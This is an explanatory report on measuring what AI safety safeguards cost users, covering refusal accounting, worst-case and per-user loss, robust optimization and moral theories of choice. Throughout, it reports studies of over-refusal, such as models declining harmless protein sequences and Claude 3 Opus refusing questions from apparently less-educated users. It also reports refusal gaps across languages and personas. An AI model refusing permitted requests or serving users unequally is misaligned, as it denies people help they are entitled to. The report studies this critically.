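None of this training taught the model to refuse anything, so the results don't show how much a refusal safeguard would reduce performance. But developers also use preference training to make models safer, and the results are a reason to check such training task by task.

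### Leaving out refused items

A refused question that the unguarded model would have answered correctly is a negative flip, and leaving refusals out of the count hides it.

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, show how much the choice can matter. BioFirewall is software that screens plans for editing genomes. To see whether language models could do part of this job, the researchers asked three Claude models to judge 844 protein sequences, made up of 482 stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 harmless controls. The models sometimes declined to give a judgment at all. These are the results for the harmless sequences:

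| Model | Declined to judge | False positives, declined items left out | False positives, declined items counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 362 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 of 362 | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 of 362 | 0.0% | 37.6% |

Sonnet looks better than Opus by the first method and far worse by the second. Sonnet's perfect score covers only the 226 harmless sequences it did not refuse to judge.

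Counting refusals as warnings also makes the models look much better at catching toxins. Sonnet's detection rate rises from 2.4% to 83.2%, and Opus's from 28.1% to 83.0%. Someone who left refusals out of the false positives but counted them as detections could wrongly report that Sonnet catches 83% of toxins with no false positives. Ali and colleagues publish both sets of rates and point out that a model can refuse without assessing the sequence, so a refusal isn't evidence that it recognized a toxin.

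These are error rates for models with their safeguards in place. Measuring how much the safeguards raise the error rates would require running the same sequences through versions without the safeguards.

### A geometric theory of why tasks differ

Young offers a mathematical explanation for why some tasks lose more than others. A language model represents text internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Young assumes that safety is one direction, v, and that each capability i has its own direction, cᵢ, in which performance improves fastest. With both directions scaled to length 1 and an angle θᵢ between them, the tax rate for the capability is

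τᵢ = (v · cᵢ)² = cos² θᵢ.

The rate is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line.

Suppose safety training moves the model's representations one unit in the safety direction, and the directions for translation and chemistry are at 100° and 120° to the safety direction. These angles are invented.

| Capability | Angle | Change in capability (cos θ) | Tax rate (cos² θ) |
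|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 100° | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| Chemistry | 120° | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The changes are in the theory's own units, so −0.50 doesn't mean half a percentage point or half of all answers. The tax rate is easier to interpret because it determines how much of the safety gain the developer would give up to protect a task. If the developer instead moves the representations one unit at right angles to the chemistry direction, chemistry is unaffected and safety still improves by √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87 units, a 13% smaller gain. Protecting translation would reduce the safety gain by less than 2%.

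Squaring the cosine removes its sign, which is a weakness of the tax rate. An angle of 60° also gives a rate of 0.25, but at that angle the same safety training would improve chemistry performance. To predict a loss, a developer needs the cosine as well as its square.

The theory also suggests that averaging a model's weights, as Lin and colleagues did, can be improved on. In the chemistry example, going halfway gives 0.5 units of safety for a chemistry loss of 0.25. Young's formula for the best possible trade-off gives 0.96 units for the same loss, because the full one-unit change can go in a better direction.

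Young proposes two main tests. Researchers could measure the directions before safety training, rank the tasks by tax rate and check whether the losses follow that order. They could also compare models of different sizes. The theory predicts that the tax will be lower in larger models for tasks like arithmetic and translation, which overlap with safety only because a small model has to fit many features into limited space. For chemistry and persuasive writing, the tax should level off above zero, because harmful and harmless uses draw on the same skills.

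Young didn't run either test. The theory fits some earlier findings, including the large reasoning losses that Huang and colleagues measured, but Young accepts that many other theories would fit them too. The theory also assumes that safety and capabilities are straight directions, that training changes the model only slightly, and that the average effect over all inputs is what matters. It doesn't cover filters outside the model.

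Yuan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that internal measurements can predict the size of a loss. Yuan measured how much training reduced the probability the model assigned to correct answers. The tasks ranked in the same order as in the test results, with extraction affected least and routing most. But the drop in probability, on a logarithmic scale, was only 1.4 times as large for routing as for tool calling, while the loss in points was almost nine times as large.

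### Noise in a long list of tasks

The main statistical objection to per-task reporting is that with enough tasks, one will look bad by chance. Suppose an evaluator tests a safeguard on 50 tasks, the safeguard harms performance on none of them, and each measured change has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest apparent loss will average about 2.25 standard errors, or 4.5 points.

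A test can easily have a standard error of 2 points. When a model answers the same questions before and after a change and its score stays about level, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of questions. On a 500-question test with 50 negative and 50 positive flips, that is √100 ÷ 500 = 2 points. Splitting the test into ten topics of 50 questions raises the standard error for each topic to about 6.3 points. The worst-looking topic would then show a loss of almost 10 points on average, even if the change had no real effect on any topic.

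One response is to require stronger evidence of a loss on each task. For a single task with a standard error of 2 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level counts any loss above 3.3 points as significant. If none of 50 tasks is harmed, there is still a 92% chance that at least one will show a loss that large. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tasks, which raises the threshold to 6.2 points and lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. This correction can change a study's conclusions. Yuan cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 variants of a common preference-training method beat the original after such a correction.

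This correction also makes real losses harder to detect. If the safeguard truly lowers the score on one task by 5 points, the corrected test will detect the loss only about 28% of the time. Less strict corrections, which limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tasks, make more sense when the aim is to decide what to investigate next.

Replication is often better. The evaluator picks the task with the largest apparent loss and tests it again on new questions. If the first result was due to chance, the expected loss on the retest is zero. Since the task was chosen before the retest, the evaluator can use the ordinary threshold of 3.3 points, which will detect a true 5-point loss about 80% of the time. For safety training, the evaluator should also repeat the training, since results can vary between runs. Yuan's routing result doesn't depend on these refinements, because the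 loss appeared in all eight runs and its mean is more than ten standard errors from zero.

Corrections and replication help to confirm that a task was harmed, but a company may want to claim that no task was. Supporting that claim requires equivalence tests, which need precise data. With a standard error of 2 points, the 90% interval extends 3.3 points on either side of the measured change, so a task can pass Yuan's 5-point margin only if its measured change is smaller than 1.7 points in either direction. Even if the safeguard harmed nothing, only about 30 of the 50 tasks would pass. Using four times as many questions per task would halve the standard error, and nearly all 50 tasks would then pass.

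## The worst-case loss

The worst-case loss is the largest loss in a stated set of tasks. For the biology filter in the earlier example, it is the 60-point loss on virology. Calculating it doesn't require weights, but someone still has to choose which tasks to include.

The set can contain tasks, groups of users, mixes of tasks or single requests. To see the difference, suppose the virologists in the example also write code, so that half their requests are about virology and half about coding.

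| What the set contains | Worst member | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Virology | 60 |
| Groups of users | Virologists | 30 |
| Mixes of tasks, in any proportions | All virology | 60 |
| Single harmless requests | A blocked question that the model would have answered correctly | 100 |

The filter is the same in every row. A claim about its worst-case loss means little unless the reader knows which set it refers to. In machine learning, a "group" is often a set of examples, such as photographs of one kind of bird, and may have nothing to do with groups of people.

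### Planning for the worst mix

Robust optimization is a general method for making decisions that hold up in bad conditions. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) traces it to a 1973 paper by Soyster. It has three steps:

1. Choose an uncertainty set, which contains every situation the decision has to withstand.
2. For each option, find the situation in the set that does the most damage.
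3. Choose the option for which that damage is smallest.

Suppose a company must choose between two filters that give the same protection. The targeted filter is the biology filter from the example, and the uniform filter lowers performance by 2 points on every task. Virology makes up 1% of requests today, but its share may grow as coding's share shrinks. Each situation is a possible mix of requests, and the damage is the average loss under that mix.

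| Highest virology share in the set | Targeted filter, worst loss | Uniform filter, worst loss | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (today's mix) | 1.05 | 2 | Targeted |
| 2% | 1.65 | 2 | Targeted |
| 3% | 2.25 | 2 | Uniform |
| No limit on the mix | 60 | 2 | Uniform |

The choice changes when the set includes virology shares above about 2.6%. Robust optimization can't determine whether the set should include them. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) points out that the user has to specify the set.

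If any mix of tasks is allowed, the worst-case loss equals the loss on the worst task. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so no mix of these tasks can lose more than 60 points, and a mix of only virology loses exactly 60. Considering a set of mixes adds information beyond the per-task list only if the set is limited, for example by a cap on how far traffic could plausibly shift.

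With sensible limits, planning for the worst case doesn't have to produce extreme decisions. In *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) describe an investor who divides money among ten risky assets and cash. They used 300 past monthly returns to compare an exact method, which treats those returns as the true probabilities, with robust methods, which guard against every return in a set. For two of the three kinds of set, the robust portfolios were nearly as good as the exact ones. When they changed the returns at random by up to 2%, at least one robust method always beat the exact method, which had relied on probabilities that were slightly wrong.

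### Training for the worst group

Researchers also use robust optimization to train models. In group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, the uncertainty set contains every mix of predefined groups of examples, so the method minimizes the loss on the worst group. The best-known study, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), includes a test called Waterbirds, in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land, so a model can score well from the background alone. In one experiment, ordinary training produced 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

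Group DRO gives each group a weight. At every step, the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses and then updates the model using the new weights. At first this made little difference on two of the three tests, because large networks can memorize their training data. Once a model gets every training example right, no group has a high loss, and the algorithm has nothing to correct. Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues kept the models from memorizing, for example by stopping training early. These are their results after tuning both methods:

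| Test | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair color in photographs) | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether two sentences agree) | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Giving rare groups more weight from the start was less reliable. On MultiNLI, it led to slightly lower accuracy on the worst group than ordinary training did.

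Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to language models in *Multi-Task GRPO*, training a small Qwen model on logic, arithmetic and pattern puzzles. They started with GRPO, a common training method in which a model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that did better than the rest. When they optimized strictly for the worst task, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst at that moment, then jumped to another task when that one became worse. The model almost stopped training on one of the puzzles.

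To prevent this, Ramesh and colleagues also accounted for how fast each task was improving, and added a parameter that controls how much the worst task matters. In a test with nine tasks, the highest value raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points compared with standard GRPO and by 6 points compared with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. But average accuracy fell as they raised the parameter. In a simpler test with three tasks, their method improved both the average and the worst task, so the two goals don't always conflict.

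The groups can change during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and re-sorts them as the model improves. The main results are average gains of about 10% over GRPO. Here, focusing on hard groups is a way to raise the average, and the groups don't correspond to subjects or users whose losses anyone could look up.

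These experiments minimized a group's errors but did not measure a safety cost, which is the increase in errors from a baseline. The group with the highest error rate may not be the one with the largest increase. For example, if a model translates a rare language correctly 20% of the time with or without a filter, translation may be its worst task, but the filter's safety cost for those users is zero. To limit the worst-case safety cost, a developer would have to apply the method to the losses Lᵢ, which requires a baseline score for every group.

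### The worst change to a model's weights

Safety training changes a model's weights, so another possible uncertainty set is all weight changes of a given size. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared typical changes with the worst one. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests, then moved the weights in random directions and repeated the tests.

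Small random changes did not change the scores, but beyond a certain distance the models lost all of these abilities. Chen and colleagues call the safe region a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B on the refusal test, they showed with 99% confidence that, at a particular distance, more than 90% of random directions do no damage. They also searched for the most harmful direction by repeatedly adjusting a change of fixed size to make the model perform worse. Even the smallest step they tested in that direction destroyed every ability.

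For changes of the same size, the typical loss is therefore about zero and the worst-case loss is total. Neither figure predicts the loss from a particular safety measure, because safety training is neither random nor designed to do as much damage as possible. The real training runs that Chen and colleagues examined fell between the two extremes. Further training by Qwen's own developers behaved much like a random change. Ten steps of training on harmful examples removed the model's refusals but left its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

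The flat region also depends on how the tester scores answers. It appears when the tester marks each answer right or wrong. If the tester instead measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer, performance changes smoothly.

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from a change in any direction, for a model that has random noise added to its weights. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per weight and the whole change has length d, the average score can fall by at most

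d ÷ (σ√(2π)),

on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.003 and d = 0.001, the limit is 13 points. Once d reaches 0.0075, the limit is 100 points and guarantees nothing. The noise itself has a length of about 250 in a model with 7 billion weights, so the guarantee covers only changes tens of thousands of times smaller than the random ones the model can withstand. A guarantee against every possible change is much weaker than the evidence about typical ones.

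### Science, biology or virology

The hardest part of measuring the worst-case loss is deciding what counts as a category. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless science questions, including 100 about biology, of which 10 are about virology. The model answers all of them correctly without a filter. The filter blocks six of the virology questions and four of the other biology questions.

| How finely the tester divides the questions | Worst category | Loss (points) |
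|---|---|---|
| Science as a single category | Science | 1 |
| Fields of science | Biology | 10 |
| Branches of biology | Virology | 60 |
| Single questions | Any blocked question | 100 |

Splitting a category can never lower the worst-case loss. A category's loss is the weighted average of the losses in its parts, so at least one part must have a loss as high as the whole category's, or higher. If the tester keeps splitting, each category eventually contains one question, and wrongly blocking that question gives its category a loss of 100 points. A filter that blocks one harmless question in a million then has the same worst-case loss as a filter that blocks everything.

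Coarse categories can hide large losses in narrow subjects. A company that reports science as a single category can truthfully state a worst-case loss of 1 point even if its filter blocks most virology questions.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a system that approves only Black men and white women. If the population is evenly divided among the four groups, the system approves half of each race and half of each gender. It looks fair by race and by gender, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. A safety filter could do something similar by blocking students who ask about viruses and professionals who ask about bacteria. With equal numbers of all four kinds of request, each subject and each type of user would show a loss of 50 points, but two of the four combinations would be blocked completely. According to *Fairness of Explanations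 in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making systems fair often pass tests on single attributes but fail on combinations of them.

Kearns and colleagues require a system to be fair only to subgroups that a reasonably simple rule can describe. If every possible subgroup counted, someone could always define one as the people the system got wrong, and no imperfect system could pass the test. Limiting the subgroups also makes it possible to check the results on new data.

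Another measure multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between its result and the overall result, which keeps tiny groups from dominating. In the science example, where the overall loss is 1 point, biology scores 10% × 9 = 0.9, virology scores 1% × 59 = 0.59, and a single blocked question scores 0.1% × 99 = 0.099. Biology is therefore the greatest concern by this measure. This is a reasonable way to find where most of the extra loss is, but it brings back some of the weighting by group size that a worst-case measure was supposed to avoid, and virologists again count for less because there are few of them.

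The choice of categories makes a large difference with real data as well. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares two ways of dividing chest X-rays. In groups based on standard records, such as patients' race, the lowest accuracy was 80%. In groups that an algorithm found in the data, it was 61%. Part of the difference may come from how common the disease was in each group, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a better description of the system's flaws.

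The amount of data sometimes determines which groups are measured. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models handle changing conditions, includes one on detecting toxicity in comments that mention different identities. The test merges some identities into larger groups and leaves one out because they had too few examples to measure accuracy well. This is sensible because the largest of many noisy losses tends to overestimate the true maximum. But it also means that a worst-case figure that seems to cover everyone may not measure the smallest groups separately, or at all.

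A good rule for measuring the losses from a safety filter is to choose categories before seeing which questions the filter blocks, and to make each one something a person might plausibly use the model for most of the time. This rule allows virology, which some people work on all day, but excludes "questions the filter blocked". People could still disagree about whether, say, vaccine design deserves its own category, so an evaluator should publish the losses at more than one level of detail.

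### Why anyone would judge by the worst case

The worst-case loss is useful partly because nobody knows how people will use a model in the future. An average needs weights, and today's weights may soon be wrong. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the example of hospital data, where the mix of tests reflects what doctors ordered at the time and can change as medical practice does. The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule is one way to decide when the probabilities are unknown. It picks the option with the best worst outcome, which for losses means the smallest worst loss.

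Complete ignorance is rare, however. A company that runs its own model can see today's traffic and roughly forecast future traffic, which justifies a limited uncertainty set more than preparing for every possible mix. The argument for preparing for every mix is stronger for a developer that publishes a model's weights and can't see how people use them.

Even complete ignorance doesn't require maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts it with the principle of indifference, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. Harsanyi's impartial observer applies this principle to people, who are easy to count. Giving each task an equal chance is more arbitrary because the result depends on how someone divides the tasks, so indifference has its own version of the category problem.

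A second reason for caution is that some losses can't be undone. If refusals cause a vaccine project to miss an outbreak, better service the following year won't reverse the harm. This matters most when the decision is also hard to reverse, but a company can loosen a filter within days if it turns out to block too much. Most refusals only take some of a user's time or make them pay for another tool. The argument therefore supports special care for a few kinds of work. An evaluator would have to identify these by their consequences, since they may not be where test scores drop most.

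The moral argument comes from Rawls, who also imagined people choosing without knowing their own place in society. His people choose principles of justice, and he thought they would refuse to gamble with their basic prospects because the stakes are enormous and they can choose only once. They would first guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. They would then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. For safeguards, this suggests giving priority to the people who bear the largest losses.

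That step is questionable, because the people who lose most from a safeguard may not be the worst off. A well-paid virologist can lose 60 points and still be much better off than a student who loses 5. Rawls also meant these principles for the basic institutions of a society, and a company's choice of filter is a much smaller decision.

Harsanyi rejected the maximin rule even for large questions. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) describes someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, a poor job and death, so it always favors New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job.

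In another of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Giving priority to the worst off means treating the patient with cancer, although the drug would do the other patient far more good. Harsanyi objects more generally that, under this rule, a tiny gain for the worst off outweighs any loss to everyone else.

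The same can happen with safeguards. Suppose a company could replace the biology filter with one that reduces virologists' loss from 60 points to 59 but raises everyone else's to 58. A company that cared only about the worst-case loss would make the change, even though the average loss would rise from 1.05 to 58.01 points.

Defenders of Rawls can answer that this misses the purpose of the principle, which is to make institutions acceptable to the people who do worst under them. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls's model expresses ideals of autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare, so their disagreement isn't a technical one about decision theory. If that's right, the aircraft example shows that maximin is a bad rule for everyday risks, but it doesn't settle how much priority the worst off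 deserve. The 58-point filter is still hard to defend on either view, since virologists gain almost nothing from everyone else's sacrifice.

If the set contains only losses of usefulness, having no safeguard minimizes the worst-case loss, because the loss is then zero everywhere. If the set also contains a pandemic that the filter might prevent, minimizing the worst-case loss favors almost any filter, however unlikely the pandemic. The worst-case safety cost is therefore less useful as the only thing to minimize than as a limit on safeguards that are worth considering for other reasons.

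### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also requires no probabilities but is often less pessimistic. An option's regret in a given situation is its loss minus the loss of the best option available in that situation. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

The rule can give a different answer from robust optimization even when both use the same uncertainty set. In the earlier example of the targeted and uniform filters, suppose virology's share of requests will be between 1% and 3%.

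| Filter | Loss at 1% virology | Loss at 3% virology | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 1.05 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

The uniform filter has the smaller worst loss. But if the company chooses it and the mix stays as it is today, users lose 0.95 points more than they would with the targeted filter. If the company chooses the targeted filter and virology grows to 3%, users lose 0.25 points more than they would with the uniform filter. Minimax regret therefore favors the targeted filter, which seems the better choice unless the company has strong reason to expect virology to grow.

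These regrets compare the filters only with each other, because the company has already decided to have one. If it could also choose to have no filter, and looked only at usefulness, having no filter would be the best option in every situation. Each filter's regret would then equal its safety cost, and minimax regret would rank the filters in the same order as the worst-case loss.

A related weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change how the existing ones rank. Suppose a supplier offers a third filter that loses 1.2 points on every task. It becomes the best choice by minimax regret. The targeted filter's largest regret rises to 1.05 points, because it loses 2.25 points in a situation where the new filter loses only 1.2, while the uniform filter's largest regret stays at 0.95. The uniform filter therefore moves ahead of the targeted one, although neither has changed.

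Harsanyi's objection applies to minimax regret too. In the example of the two jobs, someone who takes the New York job may regret missing a better career, and someone who takes the Chicago job may die in a crash. As long as death is the greater loss, minimax regret also favors New York, no matter how safe the flight is.

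## The loss to each user

A filter's average loss and its largest loss on any task both leave open how much a particular person loses. That depends on what the person uses the model for:

loss to a user = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ,

where pᵢ is the share of that user's requests that involve task i and Lᵢ is the loss on that task. This is the traffic-weighted average again, but with one person's traffic.

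In the example with 1,000 users, each person used the model for only one thing, so the 10 virologists lost 60 points each. Now suppose the company receives the same requests, but every user sends the same mix of 60% coding, 30% writing, 9% health and 1% virology. Each user then loses 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.05 points.

| | Each user has one task | Every user has the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| Losses by task (points) | 0, 0, 5, 60 | 0, 0, 5, 60 |
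| Average loss per user (points) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Users who lose anything | 10% | 100% |
| Largest loss to any user (points) | 60 | 1.05 |
| Share of the total loss that falls on the worst-affected 1% of users | 57% | 1% |

The per-task losses are the same in both situations, so to tell them apart an evaluator also has to know how many people lose something and how concentrated the loss is. These two figures can support opposite conclusions. A filter that affects 10% of users sounds better than one that affects everybody. But if each user does only one kind of task, a virologist who sends 100 requests gets 60 extra failures, whereas if everyone has the same mix of tasks, each user gets about one extra failure, which many would never notice.

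### From sessions to users

Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, doesn't show how many people ran into them. If each session has an independent chance p of triggering a safeguard, then

share of users affected at least once in n sessions = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a safeguard triggers at random in 5% of sessions, 64% of people who have 20 sessions are affected at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it instead triggers for the same people every time, it affects only 5% of users, but in all of their sessions. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, because people differ in what they ask about. The middle row below shows the result if a tenth of users trigger the safeguard in 41% of their sessions and the rest in 1%, which also averages 5%.

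| Who triggers the safeguard | Users affected in 20 sessions | Triggered sessions per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at random | 64% | 1.6 |
| Mostly one tenth of users | 26% | 3.8 |
| Always the same 5% of users | 5% | 20 |

For a given session rate, larger differences between users mean that fewer people are affected, each more often. If every user triggered the safeguard exactly once in 20 sessions, the session rate would still be 5%, but 100% of users would be affected, which is more than if triggers were independent. From the session rate alone, an outsider can therefore conclude only that between 5% and 100% of these users were affected.

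Any figure for the share of users affected also needs a stated period. If a safety measure triggered independently in 5% of sessions, it would affect 99.4% of users at least once over 100 sessions each, but the share would stay at 5% if it always affected the same people.

A fault at Anthropic in 2025, though not a safeguard, shows how much the share of requests affected can differ from the share of users affected. Three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September, and one of them sent some requests to the wrong type of server. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, and 16% at its peak. But about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. The routing was also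 "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too.

Stickiness concentrates the damage on fewer users. With independent errors at the initial rate of 0.8%, a user would have had a 30% chance of being affected after about 45 requests and a 98% chance after 500. A coding tool can send hundreds of requests in a few days, so independent errors would probably have affected far more than 30% of users, but each one less severely. This comparison is rough because the request figures cover everyone who used Sonnet 4, while the user figure covers only Claude Code.

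### The cost in different languages

Safeguards can also affect the same people repeatedly because of the language they write in. The most direct study of this, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), compared four open models with versions whose refusal behavior had been removed. It used 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from each of three over-refusal test sets, with each prompt in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for a total of 1,800.

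For every prompt, another model, GPT-5-mini, compared the two versions' answers and judged which was more helpful. It did this twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, because such judges can favor whichever answer comes first. Yoon and colleagues define the safety cost as the win rate of the version without refusals. A win rate of 50% means that the two versions did equally well. These are the results, with the other languages shown as differences from English in percentage points:

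| Model | English win rate | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | +16.1 | +20.1 | +19.3 | +20.1 | +21.1 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | +5.6 | +11.6 | +12.9 | +12.2 | +12.5 | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | −6.0 | +1.8 | +4.6 | +3.8 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | −1.8 | −10.4 | −13.3 | −13.6 | −12.4 | −10.3 |

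With Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, people who use languages other than English lose more than English speakers do. With Llama-3.3 there is almost no difference on average, and with Qwen3, English speakers lose more. Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that users of other languages "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost" therefore does not hold for all four models.

The win rates in the Gemma comparison are below 50% in every language, so the judge preferred the ordinary, safety-trained Gemma even in Thai, though its advantage was much smaller there than in English. The study is therefore better evidence that safety training affects languages unequally than that it makes Gemma less helpful in any of them.

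A larger loss might be acceptable if it came with better protection. To check, Yoon and colleagues measured how much safety training reduced unsafe answers to harmful prompts. They write that most of the other languages lose more than English and get weaker protection, but their published figures show this in only 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language. The nine are Vietnamese with three models, Arabic and Korean with two each, and Chinese and Thai with one each.

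None of the nine has large differences in both cost and protection. With Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, the extra cost is 12 to 20 points, and protection is less than 3 points weaker. With Llama-3.3, the extra cost is less than 5 points, and protection is 4 to 6 points weaker.

Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's small loss outside English to safety training that fails to take effect there. That seems too strong, since the training still cut unsafe answers in Korean from 75% to 10%. Its effect was somewhat weaker than in English, and a weaker safeguard would be expected to cause a smaller loss.

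#### Worse answers without a refusal

On the hardest of the three test sets, refusals explain most of the difference in loss between English and Vietnamese. Safety training raised Gemma's refusal rate by 22 points in English and 53 in Vietnamese, a gap of 31 points, and the gap in loss was 30 points.

On one of the easier sets, the training raised Gemma's refusals by only 1 point in English and 6 in Korean, but the loss was 25.5 points higher in Korean. Most of that difference must come from answers that were less helpful without being refusals. In one example, both versions of Qwen2.5 explained how to test security cameras, but the version without refusals also covered camera movement, connected alarms and recording the results. Yoon and colleagues classified the judge's reasons for preferring an answer, and the most common were that it gave more practical detail or covered more of the question.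 A company that counted only refusals would miss this kind of loss.

#### Could something else explain the gap?

Removing a model's refusals might damage its general abilities more in some languages than in others. Yoon and colleagues found similar damage across languages on ordinary multilingual tests. They also compared the models with and without their refusals on 300 everyday instructions with no safety content. On these, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 10.9 points to almost zero for Qwen2.5, and from 19.3 to 6.2 for Gemma. Safety training is therefore a convincing explanation for Qwen2.5's gap, but about a third of Gemma's gap remains on prompts where safety should not matter.

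Differences in answer length account for another part of the gap. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the gap fell to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. With a stronger judge, the gaps were slightly smaller and the languages ranked in the same order. Translating the answers back into English before judging them changed the average result by less than a point. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, also compared about 100 pairs each. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88–93% of the time.

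In the cleanest check, which did not remove refusals, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on 80,000 examples each. Both training sets included the same 60,000 multilingual examples. The rest were ordinary examples for one copy and English safety examples for the other. The copy without safety training won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages. This agrees with the finding that English speakers lose more with Qwen3. But nobody has run the same experiment on Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, where speakers of other languages lose more.

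*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison of English and Swahili, also reports that English speakers fared worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. An evaluator has to test each model and can't assume that the costs fall on speakers of less common languages.

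### Who the user seems to be

Researchers often study differences between users by adding a description of the user to a fixed set of questions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described someone with little education who was not a native English speaker, and 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap.

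In some refusals, Claude suggested that the question was too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. Unlike Yoon and colleagues, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had no version of the model without safety training to compare with, so their results show unequal service but not how much of the inequality a safeguard caused.

Such effects may have shrunk since then. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues told 16 open models to answer as one of 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim. Refusal rates averaged 14.7% for the Black persona and 4.2% for the able-bodied one, but the choice of task and model mattered more. Asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier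 research has probably overestimated the effect of personas.

One exception to the improvement is Gemma 2 9B, which almost never refused that task without a persona but refused it 13% of the time with one. These tests also asked the model to play a person, which is different from helping one.

Newer models can still treat simulated users differently, and not always in the direction older studies would suggest. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused political requests 1.6 times as often for users with conservative profiles as for those with liberal ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused users with White-coded profiles most often, at 22%.

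#### Stated identity and dialect

People rarely state their race before asking a question, but their dialect may suggest it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested stated race and dialect separately by asking models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when users said they were Black than when they said they were White. Instructions in African American English without a stated identity led to almost no more refusals than instructions in standard English. Another model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused a request.

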